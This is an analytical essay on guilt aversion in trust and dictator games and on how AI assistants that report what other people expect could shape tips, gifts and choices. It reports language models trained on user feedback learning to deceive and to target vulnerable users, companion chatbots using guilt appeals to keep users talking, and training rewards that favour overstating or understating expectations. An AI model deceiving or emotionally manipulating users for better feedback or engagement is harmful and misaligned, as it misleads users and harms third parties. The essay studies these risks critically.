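Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the two motives with a trust game in which the truster can send up to ten tokens and believes that the experimenter will multiply them by four. The real multiplier is two, four or six, and only the trustee knows which. A truster who sends all ten thinks the trustee has 40 and presumably expects 20 back.

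| Real multiplier | Trustee has | Guilt-averse trustee returns | Inequality-averse trustee returns | "Morally opportunistic" trustee returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The guilt-averse trustee returns what the investor expected, even if it leaves her with nothing. The inequality-averse trustee always returns half. The opportunist follows whichever of these two rules lets her keep more money each time. The greedy trustee never returns anything.

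Of 57 people in the scanner, van Baar and colleagues classified 24 as inequality-averse, 21 as opportunists, 7 as greedy and 5 as guilt-averse. Participants chose consistently, and a model fitted to part of a person's choices predicted the rest well. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, which uses the same game, gives similar shares of about 40% for inequality aversion, 40% for opportunism and 10% for guilt.

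The researchers compared brain activity in the rounds with a multiplier of four, where the first three kinds of people should return the same amount. They divided the brain into 200 regions, and in 27 of them people with similar strategies had similar patterns of activity. This suggests that people can reach the same choice through different mental processes. The evidence is less conclusive about guilt, since only five participants were guilt-averse, and the greedy participants differed from the others in what they chose as well as in how they chose it.

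Guilt was the main motive for 55% of trustees in Attanasi and colleagues' questionnaire and for about 10% in the game with the secret multiplier. Much of the gap may come from what each experiment varied. The questionnaire changed only the truster's expectation, so a trustee motivated by a dislike of inequality would give the same answer each time. The game with the secret multiplier changed the amount of money and kept the expectation fixed. That expectation also rested on a false belief, and people seem to give less weight to such expectations.

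The label "opportunist" adds to the gap. Suppose a trustee's guilt has a ceiling, as in the formula with H, set at half of what she has. She then returns 10, 20 and 20 in the three rows of the table, exactly as the opportunist does. Van Baar and colleagues can't tell from their data whether an opportunist switches between principles to save money or feels guilty only about reasonable expectations. If guilt of this limited kind explained all the opportunists' choices, 26 of the 57 participants would be guilt-averse.

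### Machines that infer motives

Cognitive scientists have automated this kind of reasoning with a method called inverse planning. A program starts with a model of how a person with given beliefs and preferences would choose, then works backwards from her choices to the beliefs and preferences that make those choices most likely.

Suppose such a program had observed the trustee at the start of this section. It considers two possibilities, guilt with a θ of 0.6 and altruism with a weight of 0.5, gives them equal probability, and assumes that people slip up 5% of the time. After a hundred acts of sharing with confident trusters it still gives them equal probability, because both predict sharing. After she grabs once from a truster with an estimate of 0.6, the probability of guilt rises to

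0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

A single observation that helps tell the motives apart is more useful than many that don't. But a program can identify guilt as a motive only if someone has included it among the candidates and recorded what trusters expected.

In 2023, Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues built an inverse-planning model of a public game in which two players each choose whether to split a large sum or try to steal it. From a player's choice, the model estimates how much he cares about money, fairness and what others think of him, and then predicts his emotions when he learns the result. Its predictions came close to those of human observers for 20 emotions, including guilt and envy, and a version with only monetary motives did worse. The model describes how onlookers interpret a player, so its success doesn't show that the player had those motives.

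Researchers have also estimated the preferences of language models by having them play the same games. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT-4 acted as if it were maximizing an average of its own payoff and its partner's. This estimate is based only on choices and payoffs, so it does not show what the system would do if its partner expected less. An experimenter could test this by varying only the partner's expectation stated in the prompt. If the system's choices changed, the reason would still be ambiguous, because the system might treat the stated expectation as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

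The word "guilt" can mislead in such estimates, whether the players are people or machines. A common formula for a dislike of inequality is

own payoff − α · max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β · max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt", but β in this formula measures only a dislike of being ahead, and the formula contains no beliefs. In the trust game, a player with a β of 0.3 shares even if the truster was certain that she would grab, while a player with simple guilt would grab in that case.

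## When an AI system tells people what others expect

Before her taxi ride, Tipper may ask an AI assistant what drivers expect. The answer can change her second-order belief, and so her tip, without changing the game form, since she still has the same money and the same tips to choose from. The assistant's statement is therefore a move in a psychological game, much like the trustee's message in the promise experiments, except that the assistant describes somebody else's expectation rather than its own plans.

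### A misinformed tipper

Suppose Tipper has 20 in her wallet and a θ of 1.5, and the driver expects 2. She doesn't know the local custom and believes whatever the assistant tells her about how much the driver expects. Because her θ is above 1, she tips exactly that amount.

| The assistant's answer | Tip | The driver gets | Her utility as she sees it | Her utility given what he really expected |
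|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 2 | What he expected | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 more than he expected | 14 | 14 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 less than he expected | 20 | 17 |

If the assistant answers 6, she overpays by 4. If it answers 0, she tips nothing and feels 2 better off than if she had heard the truth. But the driver expected 2 and is let down. With a θ of 1.5, that shortfall counts as a loss of 3 for her, so judged by his real expectation she is 1 worse off.

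The last two columns correspond to the two ways of writing simple guilt. One puts Tipper's own guess in her utility, and the other, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg use, puts in the driver's actual expectation. Both predict the same tip, but they give different results for her welfare when her guess is false. The false 0 made her better off if she minds feeling guilty, but if she minds the driver's disappointment, it led her to leave a tip she would regret if she knew what he expected.

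We can't infer from her tip which she minds, but we might from her choice of assistant. Suppose that before the trip she could choose between an accurate assistant and one that always gives comforting answers, and would then forget her choice. Someone who only wanted to avoid the feeling would pick the comforting one.

The example assumes that Tipper believes the assistant completely. Suppose she would have guessed 2, and after hearing the assistant's answer she gives it a probability of p and her own guess a probability of 1 − p. If the answer is 6, each unit she tips above 2 spares her 1.5p of guilt on average, so she tips more than 2 only if p is above two-thirds. An answer of 0 needs less credibility to change her tip. Each unit she tips then spares her 1.5(1 − p) of guilt on average, so she stops tipping once p is above one-third. If θ is 3 instead of 1.5, the two thresholds swap. In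 this model, it is easier to lower the tips of mildly guilt-prone people than to raise them, and the reverse holds for very guilt-prone people.

Real people, such as the dictators in Frankfurt and Cologne, also respond to expectations much less strongly than Tipper does, so overstating them may bring in less than the example suggests.

### What the company rewards

Suppose the taxi company runs the assistant and takes a tenth of every tip. The company earns 0.2 if the assistant tells the truth, 0.6 if it answers 6 and nothing if it answers 0. If the company trains the assistant to increase the company's earnings, it rewards the assistant for overstating what others expect. A charity has the same incentive if its assistant tells donors how much others are counting on them, as does an employer whose scheduling software tells staff that their colleagues expect them to take an extra shift.

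Suppose that Tipper rates the assistant after the ride according to how well off she feels. Her rating is highest if the assistant reports an expectation of 0, lower if it reports the truth, and lowest if it reports 6. A developer who trains the system on such ratings rewards it for understating what others expect.

Neither reward depends on what the driver really expected. Asking him for a rating too would not necessarily solve the problem. If his rating depends only on the money he receives, every unit Tipper saves is a unit he loses, so the two ratings add up to 20 whatever the assistant tells her. Telling her the truth gets a higher total than telling her 0 only if his rating also falls when he is disappointed, and even then it ties with telling her 6.

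Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the general mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Further safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

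This is good evidence that training on feedback can produce deception without any developer intending it. But the users were simulated, and none of the experiments involved statements about a third person's expectations, so applying the result to Tipper is an inference. Researchers could test it with a dictator game in which an assistant sees the recipient's guess of the gift and reports it to the dictator. One copy of the assistant would be trained on the dictators' ratings and another on the size of the dictators' gifts. If the incentives work as they do in the example, the copy trained on ratings will learn to understate the guesses, and the copy trained on gifts will learn to overstate them.

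### Whether people exploit each other's guilt

The psychologist Baumeister and his colleagues had observed that people make others feel guilty to get their way, typically by telling them how much they themselves would suffer otherwise. Cardella (2015), in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, tested whether people also do this for money. In the experiment, run at the University of Arizona, 222 pairs of students played a variant of the trust game.

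| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | $6 | $2 |
| Trust, then the kind choice | $10 | $4 |
| Trust, then the selfish choice | $0 or $6, with equal chances | $6 |

After trusting, the truster had a four-in-five chance of learning whether the selfish choice would leave him with $0 or $6. He could then tell the trustee or keep it to himself, but he could not lie. In another version he had no choice about trusting, and the results below combine both versions.

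| What the trustee heard | Trustees | Made the kind choice |
|---|---|---|
| The selfish choice would leave him with $0 | 30 | 40% |
| Nothing | 61 | 11% |
| The selfish choice would leave him with $6 | 33 | 6% |

Simple guilt predicts this order. If the truster was certain of the kind choice, he expected $10. The selfish choice would then leave him $10 short in the first row and $4 short in the last. A θ of 0.2 is therefore enough to make the trustee kind in the first row, but the last row requires 0.5. However, a trustee who wanted to raise the pair's total earnings, or to help whoever had least, would also be more likely to choose kindly after hearing that the selfish choice would leave the truster with $0. The experiment shows that people respond to news of another person's loss, but Cardella acknowledges that its design can't separate guilt from these other motives.

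Trusters made little use of this power. To use it fully, they would have had to pass along every $0 and hide every $6. Instead, 70% passed along a $0 and 60% passed along a $6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Scruples may not be the whole explanation. In a questionnaire afterwards, trusters who had disclosed a $0 figure thought that knowing it would make a selfish trustee feel guiltier, while those who had withheld it saw no significant difference. Some who withheld it may not have realised that disclosing it would help them. Such ignorance would not restrain an AI system that learns by trial and error, because training strengthens whatever worked, even if nothing in the system represents why it worked.

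People seem readier to exploit wording. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which recipients could choose the instructions dictators would read. Many picked instructions likely to earn them more. In another experiment, dictators gave less readily when the instructions used the word "boost" instead of "donate" for giving. An assistant could therefore report the driver's expectation accurately and still raise or lower the tip by its choice of words.

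### True statements and silence

Trustees in Arizona heard only true statements, yet some gave up money because of what they heard. Tipper can also be worse off for hearing the truth, for example if the driver expects a tip of 6 and she would have guessed 2.

| | Tip | Her utility as she sees it | Her utility given what he really expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is silent | 2 | 18 | 12 |
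| The assistant tells her the truth | 6 | 14 | 14 |

She feels 4 worse off for having asked. If she cares about his actual disappointment, she is 2 better off, because she would otherwise have unknowingly given him 4 less than he expected. If she cares only about how she feels, learning the truth just makes her worse off.

The driver gains 4 either way, so a user's complaint that an assistant made her feel guilty doesn't show that the assistant did anything wrong. The accuracy of a statement doesn't show that its motive was innocent, either. An editor told Cardella that some assistant professors mention an approaching tenure review when they submit a paper. The information is true and perhaps useful, but it also pressures the editor to decide quickly.

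An assistant could reduce the pressure on Tipper without hiding anything. "The driver expects 6" can sound like a demand. Adding that 6 is far above the local custom would help Tipper decide whether the expectation is reasonable. Many people care about that, although the model of simple guilt does not include it.

Saying nothing isn't neutral, because people draw conclusions from silence. The Arizona trustee who heard nothing knew that the truster might not have learned the figure, in which case the selfish choice would leave him with $3 on average. But he might also have hidden a $6. If she thought that every truster with a $6 hid it and every truster with a $0 passed it on, she should have put the average at

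1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 5

or $5. Trustees who heard nothing were in fact almost as selfish as those who heard $6, which suggests that many reasoned roughly this way. Similarly, if an assistant usually mentions tipping in countries where drivers expect it, its silence about a new country will suggest that they expect nothing there.

### Correcting mistakes about other people's opinions

Silence also leaves people's existing mistakes about what others think in place. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) anonymously surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed, even though the men in each session came from the same area.

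The researchers told half of the men the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Among those not told, 23% chose the service. Telling men the number raised this share by 9 percentage points, and the increase came entirely from men who had underestimated the support.

Three to five months later, the men reported on what their wives had done. In the group that had heard nothing, 6% of wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% had been to an interview. Among wives whose husbands had heard the truth, the application rate was 10 percentage points higher and the interview rate was 5 points higher. The study was too small to establish whether more wives had found work.

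Telling women directly about men's opinions also affected their job choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a job making calls from home and a better-paid one interviewing people in shopping malls. Of the women told nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the mall job. Telling women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised this share by 15 percentage points.

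This is the best evidence that an accurate statement about other people can change important decisions outside the laboratory. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute the effect to social image, which is closer to esteem. The result isn't evidence about simple guilt, because the beliefs were about what others approve of, not what they forecast. The information came from researchers and an employer, so we have to infer that an AI system would have a similar effect.

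The correction relieved many men of a pressure that hardly anyone wanted to apply, but a true statistic can still give a partial picture. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, though the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. An assistant could report either result accurately on its own, and its choice could influence what a couple decided.

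### Telling the driver what to expect

An assistant can also talk to the driver. Suppose his app tells him that passengers like Tipper leave 6, and his expectation rises from 2 to 6. If she doesn't know this and tips 2, she feels no guilt, but he gets 4 less than he expected. Her utility, calculated using his expectation, falls from 18 to 12, although both have the same amount of money as before. If her own assistant tells her about his new expectation, she tips 6. This information is true, so checking it against the driver's beliefs would reveal nothing wrong.

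Lowering his expectation is even harder to detect. If his app tells him to expect nothing and her assistant reports this to her, she tips nothing and feels no guilt. He receives 2 less than he otherwise would have, but he isn't disappointed.

An assistant that advised every passenger and driver in a city could even choose the tipping custom, because when θ is above 1, any tip that drivers expect can sustain itself. If the assistant told everybody that the usual tip was 5, passengers would give 5 and make the statement true, and the same would happen if it said 0 or 8.

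An assistant could use this power for good in the trust game. When both players expect the trustee to keep the money, it could lead them to expect her to share instead, which is equally self-fulfilling. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Attanasi and colleagues showed trusters the trustees' answers to a questionnaire, but those answers gave real information about one person's motives. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI system can create a custom by announcing that it exists.

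### Guilt appeals from companion apps

Some AI systems present themselves as the one who will be disappointed. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They sent each app 200 farewells, after short conversations in which GPT-4o played the user.

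In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and the next most common implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. None of the replies were manipulative in the sixth app, Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation that focuses on wellbeing. This fits the idea that incentives matter, but one app isn't enough to establish it.

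The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, four of which appear below. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply | Average extra time | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
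| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The guilt appeals worked, but apparently not by making people feel guilty. Participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they felt when they read the reply, and guilt did not explain the effect of any reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages, many of which were probably complaints, and curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint.

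People who act to avoid guilt may feel little of it. But participants rated how they felt just after the reply, before they had done anything to make up for leaving, so they should have reported some guilt if it was the main reason they stayed. Politeness seems to have mattered more. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 43% contained a courteous answer, such as "You take care of yourself too", and in 75% the participant repeated that they were leaving.

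The conversations were also short, and guilt may need a longer relationship. Five minutes of talk beforehand worked as well as fifteen, but the study compared the two only for the hint, which relies on curiosity. The result doesn't show how a guilt appeal affects someone who has talked to the same companion every day for a year.

Pleading with users to stay may make them more likely to abandon the app. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the hint and 70 after the plea to stay. Competition may therefore discourage companies from making their chatbots sound needy, but it gives them no reason to give up the hint, which kept people longest.

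### Whether people feel guilty towards machines

If a chatbot has no expectations and can't be disappointed, time spent sparing its feelings is like the extra 4 that Tipper gave the driver. Whether people make this mistake depends on how far they extend guilt to machines. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported in *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (2016) that people felt less guilt towards machines than towards other people, but just as much envy. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to cooperate with them in return. Karpus and others later found this lower willingness to cooperate in the United States but not in Japan, so it may depend on culture.

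Users of the companion apps felt similarly weak guilt but still behaved politely. Politeness evidently doesn't require strong guilt, and either one is enough to keep a user talking.

In many cases, the AI acts for a person. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues had over 3,000 people play five games, including the trust game, in which ChatGPT sometimes chose for one player, who still received the money. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people trusted less, made less fair offers and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was choosing for the other player. When they weren't sure, they behaved as they did with humans.

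They had expected ChatGPT to be selfish, but it usually made cooperative choices. Their caution therefore came from a false first-order belief, and correcting it might have made both players better off. The study also found that people let ChatGPT decide for them about 40% of the time, especially when the other player would not find out. It didn't measure guilt, but Petrova suggests that handing over the choice keeps people from feeling responsible. If so, a passenger who lets an assistant set the tip may feel less guilty about a low one, whatever the driver expected.

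What an assistant tells people about a human can still influence them. Tipper feels guilty towards the driver, so the assistant's answer can lead her to overpay even if she doesn't care about the assistant's feelings.

### Honest answers and better rewards

The most direct remedy is to have the assistant report what it thinks the driver expects and how sure it is. Such reports are calibrated if, for example, the figures it gives a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Suppose it tells Tipper there is a 70% chance that the driver expects 2 and a 30% chance that he expects 6. With a θ of 1.5, each unit she tips above 2 reduces her guilt by only 0.45 on average, less than the 1 she pays, so she tips 2. Developers could check calibration by surveying drivers.

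This would rule out both false answers to Tipper. But when an assistant's statements shape the custom, several answers can be accurate, and honesty doesn't determine which one it should give. Calibration also doesn't limit which true facts the assistant mentions or how it words them.

Another approach is to change what the developer rewards. Suppose Tipper would have guessed 5 without the assistant, and the driver expects 2. The table scores five things an assistant could do. The third column shows her satisfaction, the fourth shows her utility given what the driver expects when she tips, and the fifth shows her utility given her original guess instead.

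| What the assistant does | Tip | Her satisfaction | Using the driver's expectation | Using her original guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Says nothing | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Tells her 2, the truth | 2 | 18 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Tells her 0 | 0 | 20 | 17 | 12.5 |
| Gets the driver to expect 0, then tells her so | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12.5 |

The fourth column scores outcomes under accurate beliefs. There, the truth scores higher than either lie, but an assistant that persuades the driver not to expect his tip scores highest, because her belief about him is then accurate. The developer would also have to find out what drivers expect, which can't be learned from Tipper's ratings.

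The last column ignores any beliefs that the system has induced. Using it removes the reward for both lies and for lowering the driver's expectation. But it also penalises the truth, because it still computes Tipper's utility from her mistaken guess of 5. An assistant trained this way would learn to leave her mistakes uncorrected, as it would have with the men in Riyadh.

A developer could instead use the 2 that the driver expected before the system spoke to anyone. Telling the truth would then score 18, and nothing else would score more than 17. This works in the example, but it would also discourage good changes. If a city's passengers and drivers all disliked tipping and kept it up only out of habit, an assistant that helped them end the custom would lose points for every tip that fell short of the old expectation. And once most people consult such systems, nobody will know what drivers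 would have expected without them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with systems that can change what people want. It compares eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, including one that judges everything by a person's original preferences. Each definition either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The analysis is theoretical and concerns preferences, so extending it to beliefs about others' expectations is an inference. However, the table suggests that the same trade-off arises.

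### Rules against manipulation

Companies also write rules for their systems. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version, dated 29 October 2026, of the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its five main values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, agency means strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

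These values cover much of Tipper's problem. Honesty rules out telling her 6 or 0, and care means giving some weight to the driver's disappointment even though he isn't the user. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also committed the company not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged.

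The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out something the user would probably want to consider, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. For Tipper, this suggests telling her what the driver expects and letting her decide what to do.

But the values can conflict. If Tipper asks for help feeling good about a small tip, reassuring her would be faithful to her intent, but honesty and care favour telling her that the driver was counting on more. Mowshowitz notes that such conflicts are frequent, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

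AI models also don't always follow their written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, with both the developers' own models and other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its company's rules 79% of the time on average, and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. That model is now old. But according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully meet the new standard, and it is exploring training methods to close the gap. A test for Tipper's case would have to compare what a model tells users about other people's expectations with what those people actually expect, which a judge can't do by reading only the conversation.
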